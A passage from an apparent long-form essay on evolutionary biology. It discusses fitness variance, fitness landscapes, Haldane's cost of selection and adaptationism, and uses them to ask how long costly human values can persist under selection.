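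Measuring genetic variation in fitness itself avoids the difficulties of studying single traits. The genetic variance in relative fitness equals the proportional rise in mean fitness that selection would produce in one generation if nothing worked against it. Some populations seem to have almost none. *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird* (Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis, 2022) reports estimates near zero, with wide uncertainty, from 28 years of records on about 6,000 common terns. *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness* (McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar result for red squirrels. But in 2022 a team led by Timothée Bonnet analysed long-term records from 19 wild bird and mammal populations and found that the variance was often substantial and averaged about twice the earlier estimates.

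A variance of 0.1, for example, would raise mean fitness by 10% per generation, to about two and a half times its starting value after ten generations. Wild populations do not keep growing like that. Where the variance really is that large, something such as harmful mutations, worsening conditions or improving rivals must undo the gains about as fast as selection makes them.

### Selection on human genes

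*Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of 109,120 Icelanders. The researchers gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants linked to years of schooling. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, even after accounting for how much schooling they had received. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. At that pace, it would fall by one standard deviation in 1,000 years. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling, so the full genetic influence could be falling two or three times as fast.

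Schooling rose throughout the period. Kari Stefansson, a co-author of the paper, stressed this in a statement quoted by ZME Science and credited the education system. Selection was acting against a disposition toward schooling, but schooling became more common because people were spreading it by other means. Eighty years in one country is also a short period for projecting a trend, especially one that depends on who has children and when.

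Ancient DNA covers far longer periods. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, together with 6,438 modern genomes. Migration can make a variant more common without selection if the newcomers already carry it. To account for this, the researchers predicted how common each variant should be from people's genetic relatedness, then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. They counted a consistent trend over time as evidence of selection.

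There was strong evidence of selection in 479 regions of the genome. The median selection coefficient, leaving out a group of immune genes, was 0.86% per generation. A steady disadvantage of that size would reduce a variant from 50% of chromosomes to about 3% in 10,000 years, or 400 generations. This median overstates typical selection, because weaker cases are harder to detect. Directional selection accounted for only 2.16% of all change in variant frequencies.

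The main objection to such scans is that a small error in correcting for uneven ancestry can look like selection at thousands of variants at once. Akbari and colleagues found an overwhelming trend in the genetic score for height before they made this correction, and none afterward. Of 38 regions that earlier scans had reported outside the immune group, 20 did not reappear in theirs, mostly for the same reason. They also had to adjust their own method because its raw test statistic was nearly five times too large. They set the threshold at the point where variants with stronger evidence of selection were no longer more likely to affect traits in living people, and tested the procedure on simulated populations. Their larger claim of at least 3,800 selected regions is less secure, because they expect half the entries on the list it comes from to be false.

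The polygenic results need the most caution. The genetic score for schooling rose by 0.63 standard deviations over 10,000 years, mostly before 2,000 years ago. The trend was the same when the score used effects estimated in East Asians, whose ancestry has a different structure, and comparisons within families supported it more weakly. But hardly anyone went to school during that time, so selection must have acted on something else that the same variants influence. Akbari and colleagues could not tell what it was, and the variants overlap heavily with those that affect the risk of type 2 diabetes.

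The score in Iceland fell about 16 times as fast as the ancient score rose. The ratio is rough because the two scores are not identical, but it fits the pattern in Uyeda's data, where change is fast over short periods and slow over long ones.

Selection on some single variants has reversed over thousands of years. One version of the immune gene TYK2, which makes tuberculosis much more likely in people with two copies, rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, with an advantage of 2.3% per generation. It then fell to about 3%, with a disadvantage of 1.9%. A variant that raises the risk of multiple sclerosis rose and fell in a similar way. No field study lasts long enough to catch reversals this slow, so selection could be as steady from year to year as Morrissey and Hadfield thought and still change direction every few thousand years.

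### In what sense selection is weak

Selection on a trait can be strong while selection on each gene behind it is weak. If a variant shifts a trait by *a* standard deviations, its selection coefficient *s* is roughly *a* × β, where β is the selection gradient on the trait. Akbari and colleagues take 0.01 as a plausible value of *a* for a typical variant, which gives *s* = 0.0016 when β is 0.16. In about 20 generations, the trait moves by a standard deviation while the odds of carrying any one such variant change by about 3%, which would be hard to notice from the genes alone.

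Net selection over long periods is weaker still. If a trait with a heritability of 0.3 moves at most one standard deviation in 10,000 generations, then by the breeder's equation its average gradient is below about 0.0003, roughly a five-hundredth of the median in the 2001 survey. That average is a poor measure of slack, because a population held at an optimum by stabilising selection has an average gradient of zero even though any variant that takes its carriers far from the optimum disappears quickly.

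Selection is weak on most single genes, and its net effect on most traits is weak over long periods, but it can't safely be assumed to be weak against an individual that departs from what currently works. The field evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a value to survive erosion if it lowers its holders' fitness by the same amount in every generation. Suppose holders pass such a value on faithfully and it lowers their fitness by 6% per generation, which is what the corrected median implies for an individual one standard deviation from the average in the unfavorable direction. The value's share would fall from a half to 1% in about 77 generations, or less than 2,000 years. Traits in nature that lower fitness seem to last longer than that mainly where the effect reverses, or where some benefit that the biologists did not measure offsets it.

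## Fitness plateaus: when many forms do equally well

Selection puts a trait at risk only if some rival form does better. Where several forms do equally well, all of them can persist until chance removes some. Biologists describe such cases with the fitness landscape, a picture that the American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each location is a genotype, one particular version of an organism's genes, and its height is the genotype's fitness. Genotypes that differ by a single mutation are neighbours. A peak is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours, and a valley is a set of less fit genotypes that separates a population from a fitter genotype. A plateau is a set of genotypes so nearly equal in fitness that selection does not favour any of them over the others.

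Wright worried about peaks because selection takes a population up the nearest slope and holds it at the top, even if much higher peaks stand elsewhere. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) calls the fitness landscape an enormous oversimplification, since it maps genes directly to fitness and omits most of the biology in between, but biologists still find it useful.

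### Networks of forms that work

A genotype can have thousands of neighbours, whereas a walker on a hillside can move in only a few directions. The biologist John Maynard Smith explained why this matters with a word game, published by Lewis Carroll in 1879, in which players change one letter at a time and every step must be a real word. In *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space* (1970), Maynard Smith turned WORD into GENE by way of WORE, GORE and GONE. Strings of letters stand for proteins, and real words stand for proteins that work. He argued that natural selection can produce new proteins only if working proteins are more like four-letter words, most of which are connected by such steps, than eight-letter words, which form small, isolated groups.

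He had already given a rough condition for this in *Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962). If a fraction f of all sequences work, and each sequence has N neighbours, then a sequence has fN working neighbours on average. Most working sequences join into a continuous network when fN is greater than one, and form islands when it is less than one. A gene of 300 DNA letters has 900 neighbours, because each letter can change into three others, so a network forms if more than about one sequence in 900 works. In a gene twice as long, about one in 1,800 is enough. The calculation treats working sequences as randomly scattered, although real ones are not.

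The evolutionary biologist Sergey Gavrilets extended this reasoning to whole organisms in the 1990s. He argued that with thousands of genes, well-adapted genotypes form a nearly flat network across the landscape, with holes where gene combinations do not work. A population can move a long way along the network without losing fitness. But Gavrilets's "holey" landscapes leave out the small differences in fitness that the erosion argument depends on.

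Researchers were able to study such networks by computer using RNA. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of unit that folds back on itself, and its shape largely determines what it does. In 1994 Schuster, Fontana and colleagues, in *From Sequences to Shapes and Back*, used a program that predicts the shape from the sequence. There are far more sequences than shapes, and a few shapes are very common while many are rare. *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes* defines the neutral network of a shape as all the sequences that fold into it, with a link between any two that differ in exactly one unit. The network may be connected or split into several separate pieces. Schuster and colleagues found extensive networks throughout the space of sequences. They also found that any sequence could be turned into one with any of the common shapes by changing a few units, far fewer than the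 chain contains. A population drifting along a network can therefore come within one mutation of a fitter shape without crossing a valley.

These networks can be huge. *Neutral network sizes of biological RNA molecules can be computed* estimates that more than 10^22 sequences fold into the predicted shape of one short RNA from a heat-loving microbe, though that is less than a hundred-millionth of all sequences of that length. Calling the networks neutral assumes that molecules with the same predicted shape are equally fit, but they can differ in stability, and selection may act on that. There is less evidence for proteins, and *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* notes that researchers have few tools for tracing paths between distantly related proteins.

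### How selection creates plateaus

Hartl, Dykhuizen and Dean (1985) argued that selection itself brings organisms onto plateaus. An enzyme speeds up one step in a chain of chemical reactions. While that step is slow, it limits the whole chain, so a faster enzyme helps a great deal. Once the step is much faster than the others, they limit the chain instead, and more speed adds almost nothing. Selection therefore improves the enzyme only up to a drift barrier like Lynch's, where the benefit of the next improvement is about 1/(4Ne) or less. Many small changes to the enzyme are then nearly neutral, whether they speed it up or slow it down.

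An enzyme that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to make leucine, a building block of proteins, provides an example with real numbers. *Pervasive Cryptic Epistasis in Molecular Evolution* fits this curve to measurements of it:

fitness = 1.0005x / (0.00032 + x)

Here x is the enzyme's performance, with the normal version at 1. The table gives the change in fitness that the curve implies.

| Performance relative to normal | Change in fitness |
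|---|---|
| 1% | −3.1% |
| 10% | −0.29% |
| 50% | −0.032% |
| 200% | +0.016% |
| unlimited | +0.032% |

A bacterium that lost half the enzyme's performance would lose only 0.032% of its fitness. Whether that makes the top of the curve a plateau depends on the population's effective size. With an effective size of 1,000, the threshold 1/(4Ne) is 0.025%, so selection would have little effect on a mutation that doubled performance. But *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* puts the effective size of *E. coli* above 10^8. At that size, even a 1% improvement in the enzyme, which raises fitness by about 0.0003%, is more than a thousand times the threshold. The curve alone therefore does not make such changes neutral in *E. coli*. Neutrality also depends on the environment. The measurements come from bacteria that had to make their own leucine, whereas in nature leucine is abundant and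 selection on the enzyme is much weaker.

Many enzymes in many organisms have curves of this shape, according to *Recent insights into the genotype–phenotype relationship from massively parallel genetic assays*. The same review describes an exception, an enzyme whose versions in three species all performed below the best level for the experimental conditions, so mutations could still improve them. Hartl and colleagues listed other complications, including enzymes that have several functions or one sharply defined best level of activity. Making too much of an enzyme may also waste materials, which would turn the plateau into a peak.

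### Bacteria that have not stopped improving

If diminishing returns put whole organisms on plateaus, a population in constant conditions should eventually stop improving. Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, which began in 1988, is the best test so far. It follows 12 populations of *E. coli* descended from one ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh glucose solution, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive to compete against the bacteria's descendants.

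In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. In both, fitness rises more and more slowly. With t as the number of generations and the ancestor's fitness as 1, the first curve has a ceiling at 1.70 and the second has none:

with a ceiling: 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

without a ceiling: (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

The curve without a ceiling fitted better. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then tested both curves against data from 10,000 more generations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with the nine populations that the standard method could still measure, and all nine had improved. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1% on average. The curve with a ceiling predicted 1.3%, and the other predicted 3.9%. A later reanalysis, *Quantifying microbial fitness in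 high-throughput experiments*, also found that the curve without a ceiling fitted better when fitness was measured per generation.

No finite experiment can rule out a ceiling on fitness, and improvement has become very slow. On the better-fitting curve, fitness at generation 60,000 rises by about 0.00016% per generation, roughly 300 times more slowly than at the start. Even so, a lineage that stopped improving at generation 40,000 would have been about 5% less fit than its rivals by generation 60,000, and it would not last long in the same flask. These bacteria were not on a plateau, although some of their enzymes may have been. When further changes to one enzyme add little fitness, selection can still act on thousands of other genes, and in populations this large it can act on very small advantages.

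The populations also did not become equally fit. Lenski and colleagues compared the five with no obvious peculiarity and found that their fitness still varied, with a standard deviation of 1 to 2%. Another population had both the lowest fitness and the smallest recent gains, perhaps because it had evolved into a form with few improvements nearby. All of them survive because each is kept in its own flask and does not compete with the others.

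### Many peaks, most of the high ones within reach

Forms that compete less well could also survive if they were stuck on low peaks, as Wright feared. Papkou and colleagues tested this on an *E. coli* enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim targets. They edited nine DNA letters of its gene to make nearly all 262,144 possible versions, grew the bacteria together in the drug, and calculated each version's fitness from the change in how common it was. Of the 514 peaks in the landscape, only 74 were high, and 408 were less fit than the normal version.

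The researchers then simulated a million populations, each starting from a random version and moving by single mutations. Of these, 76.5% reached a high peak, usually after five or six mutations. The high peaks have very wide slopes, which Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) compares to Mount Fuji rather than the Matterhorn. At least in this landscape, low peaks give less competitive forms little protection. The result covers three positions in one protein, so it is uncertain how far it generalises.

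Still, when the researchers ran 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 starting points, a typical starting point led to about 30 different high peaks, and chance largely determined which one a population reached. But these peaks differ in fitness, so they do not form a plateau. If populations from different peaks competed, selection would favor the fitter one.

Experiments can also make a fitness landscape look flatter than it is. Even with six repeats, the researchers had little power to detect fitness differences below 5%, and 11% of neighbouring versions differed by less than that. But a steady disadvantage of 5% per generation exceeds the slack over 100 generations.

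### Survival of the flattest

Two forms that reproduce equally fast may still differ in how well they withstand copying errors. Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and colleagues studied this with self-copying computer programs in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001). From each of 40 ancestors they evolved two populations, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the program that evolved at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers had the members of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower program won in all 12 once the rate was high enough. It was on a lower but flatter part of the fitness landscape, where mutations did less harm, so the researchers called the effect "survival of the flattest".

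Suppose a fast type makes 1.5 copies for every copy a slow type makes, and each copy has U new mutations on average. If 90% of mutations disable the fast type but only 30% disable the slow one, the shares of copies that still work are e^(−0.9U) and e^(−0.3U). The fast type then leaves 1.5 × e^(−0.6U) working copies for each one the slow type leaves, which is less than one when U exceeds about 0.68.

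The same effect operates on a plateau, where both types copy themselves equally fast. If U is 0.01 and the other numbers stay the same, the sturdier type gains 0.6% on its rival each generation, which cuts the rival from half the population to about 0.25% in 1,000 generations. Wilke and Adami (2003) describe this as pressure towards regions where neutral neighbours are most common. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* applies the idea to Maynard Smith's game, treating all real words as equally fit. The path from WORD to GENE runs through a dense core of words with many neighbours, while the path from OPUS to ARTS follows a narrow ridge that populations hardly ever cross.

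The advantage of sturdiness cannot exceed U, so it is tiny when copying is accurate. People copy values much less accurately than cells copy DNA, which should make the effect stronger. A custom that still works when newcomers only half understand it has an advantage over one that works just as well, but only when everyone follows it exactly.

### Ways of life that compete equally well

Where several ways of life compete equally well, selection does not favor one over another. Suppose two villages are equally good at feeding and defending themselves, but people in one spend their evenings singing while people in the other carve wood. If both customs are equally easy to pass on, neither puts its village at a disadvantage. The same would hold for people who have different ultimate goals but behave alike in the meantime.

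Diminishing returns extend this protection to values that do take time or resources. A farmer who gives up a tenth of the harvest to play music may lose a child in a hungry year. If the barn already holds more than the family can eat, the same sacrifice hardly affects fitness, unless the family could have used the extra grain to raise more children or buy more land. This is most likely where success means meeting a fixed need. In a war, by contrast, an army slightly weaker than its enemy can lose everything, even if it is much stronger than past armies.

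Lenski's bacteria also suggest that a plateau in one activity protects music only if no other activity offers more. More work in the fields may bring the farmer nothing, but a rival who gives up music can spend those hours on something that still brings returns, such as making weapons or recruiting followers. The fitness lost to music is therefore whatever the best alternative use of the time would have brought.

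Population growth can turn a plateau into a slope. A disadvantage of 0.01% is nearly neutral at an effective population size of 1,000 but not at a million. Even at the larger size, selection would take thousands of generations to erode a value much.

A new environment can act much faster. Some of the mutations on the high peaks that Papkou and colleagues mapped also protect bacteria against a chemically modified version of trimethoprim, but at least one does not. Switching to the modified drug would therefore favor some forms over others that had done about equally well before. Similarly, a long drought could end the balance between the two villages if people who sing together every evening are more willing to share their grain.

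## The costs and speed limits of selection

The fitter of two forms spreads only as individuals with the other form die or leave fewer young. A population can lose only so many members this way each generation, and several biologists have tried to derive a speed limit on selection from this. Such a limit would give values extra slack, because selection could erode only a few at a time.

### Haldane's cost of selection

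The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane made the best-known calculation in a 1957 paper (reprinted in his *Selected Genetic Papers*, 1990). He counted selective deaths, those that would not have happened if every individual had survived as well as the best type. In one London district, for example, 95.5% of babies survived their first month, compared with 98.5% of those near the best birth weight. Out of 1,000 babies, 45 died, but only 15 would have died at the higher survival rate, so 30 of the deaths were selective.

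Kimura and Crow (1969), in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, gave a short derivation of the cost for organisms with one copy of each gene. Suppose the better variant has a share p of the population and an advantage s. Selective deaths take a fraction s(1 − p) of the population each generation, while the better variant's share rises by sp(1 − p). Each small rise in the share therefore takes 1/p times as much in deaths. Adding these up from the starting share, p₀, until the variant has taken over gives

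total selective deaths = ln(1/p₀) × population size

The total cost does not depend on the advantage s, because a larger advantage means more selective deaths per generation but for fewer generations. The table gives the cost for several starting shares, and how often a population can complete a replacement if selective deaths remove a tenth of each generation.

| Starting share of the better variant | Cost, in multiples of the population | Generations per replacement |
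|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 138 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 92 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 46 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 7 |

In organisms with two copies of each gene, a better variant can be partly hidden while it is rare, which raises the number of selective deaths needed for it to replace the old one. Haldane put the usual total at 10 to 100 times the population size and took 30 as typical. If selection removes a tenth of each generation, one replacement then takes 300 generations, or 7,500 years for humans. Haldane judged a tenth to be common in nature, but accepted that selection could be several times stronger, as it was when dark moths replaced pale ones in polluted woods. However, he calculated that one replacement every 7.5 generations would cut a species' fitness to about 2% of its potential, a level at which it could hardly survive.

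The last row of the table matters most for values. Nearly all the cost of selection arises while the better variant is rare, so Haldane's limit protects an established value much more against a new rival than against one that half the population already holds.

The mathematician William Feller objected that Haldane had ignored changes in population size and that the true cost could be much lower. Kimura and Crow replied that Haldane had calculated the proportions of genes, not their numbers. They also interpreted the limit more mildly, arguing that a species without enough spare fertility need not shrink. It may instead replace its variants more slowly, and perhaps eventually lose to a species that evolves faster.

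### How one death can count against many variants

Haldane's calculation treats the deaths for each replacement as separate. John Maynard Smith challenged this in *"Haldane's dilemma" and the rate of evolution* (1968) with a model in which selection works by a threshold. Suppose each rat's food store depends equally on 100 habits, half the rats follow the worse version of each, and a hard winter kills the 10% of rats with the smallest stores. Each worse habit then puts its holders at a disadvantage of about 3.9%. If each death were instead due to a single habit, the same number of deaths would produce a disadvantage of only 0.2%. The threshold makes selection more efficient because each death removes all of that rat's worse habits at once. If the habits explained only a quarter of the variation in food stores, and luck the rest, the disadvantage would still be about 2%.

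Many human contests have thresholds, as when fifty firms bid for ten contracts. In such contests Haldane's limit gives values little protection.

Kimura accepted Haldane's cost of selection and used it to support his neutral theory. *Darwinian and Non-Darwinian Evolution* recounts his 1968 argument that if all DNA changed as fast as the genes for proteins such as haemoglobin, making so many replacements by selection would require too many selective deaths, whereas drift requires none. The entomologist P. J. Darlington compared six hypothetical cases and concluded that Haldane had overstated the cost, but that it was still too high for complex organisms ever to finish adapting to a changing environment. On his account, most species are only slightly better than their competitors for the time being.

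The most general modern limit comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measured what selection achieves in bits, by comparing the outcomes that are likely with selection to those that are likely without it. Deciding which of two equally likely variants a population ends up with takes one bit. They proved that

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

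where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual. C measures how much fitness varies within the population, and when selection is weak it is about 0.72 times the variance in relative fitness. If relative fitness has a standard deviation of 10%, C is about 0.007. Earlier limits lacked the factor N and would have allowed one bit about every 140 generations. With N = 10,000 and k = 1, the new bound allows 72 bits in a single generation.

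A population comes near this bound only when selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection mostly makes a variant take over the population sooner, which adds no information if the variant would have taken over anyway. In the extreme case, where only carriers of one new variant can reproduce, a unit of C yields one bit instead of up to N.

Hledík and colleagues also simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 freely shuffled genes, each with a version that raised fitness by 1%. In a population this small, drift almost swamps a difference of that size. Selection still maintained 88 bits across the genes, which implies that the better version prevailed at about two-thirds of them, rather than the half expected by chance. Drift therefore gives values less protection than it seemed to. A value may lower fitness too little for selection to determine whether it survives, but among a thousand such values,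 selection will have removed noticeably more than chance would.

Real populations may stay far below the bound. The paper calculates that selection could in principle have specified 10% of the human genome within a million generations, but describes this as unlikely because some selection was probably strong and some may have reversed earlier gains.

### Interference and the cost of complexity

In a population that reproduces without shuffling its genes, two improvements that arise in different individuals cannot combine. A strain with a 2% advantage over the original type will spread at first, but it will decline by about 1% per generation once a strain with a 3% advantage makes up most of the population. *How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory* calls this clonal interference and notes that it happens consistently in Lenski's bacteria. Hledík and colleagues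 found that selection maintained less information at any given cost when genes were not shuffled.

The same happens to values if people copy them as packages. Suppose one firm gains by cutting holidays and another by cutting research, and newcomers imitate one firm or the other in full. The two cuts then compete with each other, and the industry may keep either its holidays or its research for a long time. This protection disappears if newcomers can combine the profitable habits of both firms.

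Improvements can also be harder to find in complex organisms. The geneticist H. Allen Orr showed this in 2000 using Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of adaptation. In the model, an organism is a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and fitness falls with distance from an ideal point. A mutation moves the organism in a random direction. A mutation whose size is a fifth of the distance to the ideal has about a 38% chance of bringing the organism closer when there are 10 traits, 16% when there are 100, and less than 0.1% when there are 1,000. Orr calculated that the rate of adaptation falls at least in proportion to the number of traits, which he called the cost of complexity.

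The model assumes that every mutation disturbs every trait. The cost is much smaller when a change affects only a few traits. A firm can cancel its summer concert without affecting much else, but a village where people also use concerts to settle quarrels and arrange marriages may lose more than it saves by cancelling them. So complexity protects a value only to the extent that other useful things depend on it. People can also choose which changes to try, so they rely less on random ones.

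### Climbs too long to finish

In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev asked whether a population can reach even a local fitness peak in a reasonable time. Kaznatcheev distinguished easy fitness landscapes, where a population can reach a peak in a moderate number of steps, from hard ones, where it cannot. On a hard landscape, a population can keep improving more or less indefinitely even if its environment never changes.

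The proof uses the NK model, in which an organism has N genes and the effect of each depends on K others. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), Kaznatcheev showed that when K is at least two, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long in the number of genes. This result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

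A stronger result depends on an unproven assumption about PLS, a class of problems that involve finding any local optimum. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves all of these problems. If they are right, no evolutionary process, even one that crosses valleys, can quickly reach a local peak on every NK landscape.

The climb to a fitness peak can be long even when the landscape isn't rugged. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a landscape, constructed by Kaznatcheev, whose single peak differs from the starting genotype in only two genes. With 2n genes, a population that always takes the fittest available mutation needs 2^(n+1) − 2 steps to reach the peak, which is 6 steps for 4 genes, 2,046 for 20, and about 2 × 10^15 for 100. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) explains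 that landscapes of this type always have a short uphill route as well, so the delay comes from the rule for choosing steps. On other single-peaked landscapes, *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) finds that every uphill route can be exponentially long.

These results are about worst-case landscapes. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) proves that climbs are always short when the interactions that can switch a mutation between helpful and harmful form a tree, with no loops. Kaznatcheev left open how common hard landscapes are in nature. Climbs were short in the antibiotic-resistance landscape that Papkou and colleagues mapped, but their map covers only nine DNA letters, so it cannot show how much longer climbs become with hundreds of genes.

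Very long climbs also run into the drift barrier. If the 100-gene climb raises fitness tenfold in total, its average step raises fitness by about one part in 10^15, which is too small for selection to act on reliably in any realistic population. The population would stall on something like a plateau long before reaching the peak.

Even on a hard fitness landscape, a population far from any peak loses a value if dropping it would increase the population's current fitness. Kaznatcheev's result therefore counts against predictions that competition must end in one fully optimised form, but it doesn't help much in predicting how long a value such as music will last.

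### When technology changes faster than selection works

Selection also fails to finish when the best form keeps changing. Guive Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that technology now changes so fast that the best institutions for one period don't have time to replace the rest. Suppose 1% of states have an institution whose advantage lets it grow 2% a year faster than its rivals. It would take about 230 years to reach half of all states. If a new technology cancels the advantage after 50 years, fewer than 3% of states will have adopted the institution.

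By contrast, farming had thousands of years to spread. It fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought foragers over territory, and foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Assadi points out that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, so most people would probably not have chosen the change. He argues that if technological progress slows or stops, selection may again have time to spread whatever institutions compete best.

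Fast change protects a value only if the value's disadvantage changes with the technology. A guild system may be a handicap with steam engines and an advantage with another technology. But someone who spends a tenth of their income on art forgoes some growth under almost any technology, so selection against art keeps accumulating as technologies change. Assadi's argument therefore explains why institutions remain varied better than it explains why people can keep spending on things that never help them compete.

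In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom explained the present variety differently, arguing that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium because their desires evolved in conditions that no longer exist. Anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks, yet few people do, and couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom expected that if technology and society stayed as they were, people would evolve a direct desire for offspring or an aversion to birth control. Beliefs that favour large families might spread through culture sooner.

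Robin Hanson's 2009 essay *This Is the Dream Time* also treats present wealth as temporary. Assadi explains that if people can extract only limited wealth from fixed resources, income per person must stop growing, and population growth could then bring incomes down to subsistence. The industrial era would be a brief period of wealth between two long periods of scarcity. As the arithmetic of the odds showed, present wealth creates slack only while people spend it on things other than children. Hanson's and Bostrom's arguments therefore both depend on whether selection will make people want larger families again.

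### The test case of fertility

Differences in fertility are large enough for selection to act quickly. Bostrom cites figures that put the reproductive fitness of Catholic women about 20% above that of women of other religions. If this advantage stayed constant and every child kept the parents' religion, non-Catholics would fall from half the population to 1% in about 25 generations, or 630 years.

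Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that forecasts of a stable or shrinking world population overlook the inheritance of family size. Children from large families make up more of the next generation, and they tend to have larger families themselves. Average family size rises each generation by its heritability times its variance, divided by its mean. Suppose women average 1.6 children, with a standard deviation of 1.3 and a heritability of 0.2. If nothing else changed, the average would rise by 0.21 children per generation and pass 2.1, roughly the replacement level, in less than three generations. But a shift in housing costs or education could easily lower fertility by as much in the same time.

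Samuel Arenberg and colleagues replied in 2022 that fertility passes from parents to children too weakly to guarantee growth. In a simple example, couples in one group raise three children each, while other couples raise 1.5 and none of their children join the group. If 60% of the group's children stay, each couple leaves only 1.8 successors within it, and the group shrinks. It grows only if more than two-thirds stay.

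Weak transmission in general doesn't rule out strong transmission in a few groups. Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposed birth control and averaged nine children per woman, according to a 1953 study. A group with families that large grows even if only a quarter of its children stay and raise families of the same size. Long-run growth therefore depends less on how closely children resemble their parents on average than on whether such groups can keep their fertility high and retain enough of their members.

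Small-family values can survive even if growth returns. Suppose 70% of the children in the three-child group stay and the rest adopt the outsiders' way of life. The group then grows by 5% per generation, and in the long run so does the whole population. People with small families still settle at 60% of the population, because converts from large families keep joining them. Their disadvantage is large and permanent, but their values persist because copying is not faithful, as the second premise of the erosion argument requires. However, groups that keep more of their children would grow faster, so selection would also favour whatever makes children stay. If retention rose to 90%, the share with small families would fall to 20%.

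## Traits that persist without being adaptive

The practice of having small families can persist because people from large families keep adopting it. Other traits persist with no known fitness benefit, and biologists have long disagreed about how to explain them. Such a trait may have a hidden benefit, in which case slack isn't needed to explain its survival. But if it has no benefit and reduces fitness, its survival gives some idea of how large a disadvantage can persist under selection, and for how long.

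### Three kinds of adaptationism

Adaptationism is the view that natural selection and the adaptations it produces are central to evolution. In *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith (2001) separated three claims that biologists often treat as one. Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is so powerful and so little constrained that biologists can largely predict what evolves by considering selection alone. Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is the central puzzle of biology and that selection solves it. Methodological adaptationism is the advice that researchers should look first for good design, even if they end up finding something else.

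None of these claims implies another. Godfrey-Smith suspects that Richard Dawkins accepts the explanatory claim but not the empirical one. Even if selection accounted for only 1% of genetic change at the molecular level, Dawkins could answer that this is the 1% that matters, because it produces eyes and wings.

Empirical adaptationism is the claim that matters most for slack. If it holds for values as well as bodies, music and kindness have survived because they are adaptive, and they are at risk once they stop being adaptive. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed a test in 1994. Biologists would predict a trait from selection alone, then add drift, constraints and other known factors, and see whether the prediction improves. The claim would be right if the additions made little difference for the great majority of traits.

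### By-products

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) attacked both the empirical claim and the advice. A dome on rounded arches leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, where the arches meet, whether or not anyone decorates them. In St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor could mistakenly think the builders made the spaces for the mosaics.

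They argued that many features of organisms are by-products in the same sense, and exist because selection favoured something else. Selecting mice for body size alone also changes their brain size, by about 3% for every 10% change in body size. Some clams have colour patterns although they live buried in sediment, where nothing can see them.

They complained that biologists accept adaptive stories too easily. In 1976 David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away. The returning males attacked the dummy and their mates much less after the eggs had been laid. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity only while it can still reduce how many offspring they father. But he had shown the same males the same dummy three times, so they may have learned to ignore it. He could have distinguished between these explanations by testing a male that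 first saw the dummy after laying, but he did not. When another team found no such behaviour in a related species, it proposed a second adaptive story to explain both results.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended adaptationism by pointing out that biologists have repeatedly puzzled over apparently bad design and later found that it worked better than they had thought. Looking for the best design can also reveal constraints, because a gap between that design and the real organism suggests that something other than selection is involved. George Williams also defended selection, but in 1966 he called adaptation a "special and onerous" concept that biologists should use only where they need it.

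Dennett's point is a good reason to keep looking for functions, but we can't use it to estimate how many useless traits remain. Biologists can report a function when they find one, but they can rarely prove that a trait has none.

### What happens when a trait loses its use

A better test is to follow traits that are no longer useful. Biologists call selection on a trait relaxed when the trait stops improving fitness, as defences do when animals colonise an island without predators. Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009) predicted how fast such traits should decay in *Relaxed selection in the wild*. A trait that substantially reduces fitness should disappear quickly, because selection now acts against it. A trait that has no effect on fitness should decay slowly, as mutations that damage it build up. Decay should be slowest where the trait shares genes or nerve circuits with something still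 useful, although if the trait reduces fitness at all, selection favours mutations that break the connection.

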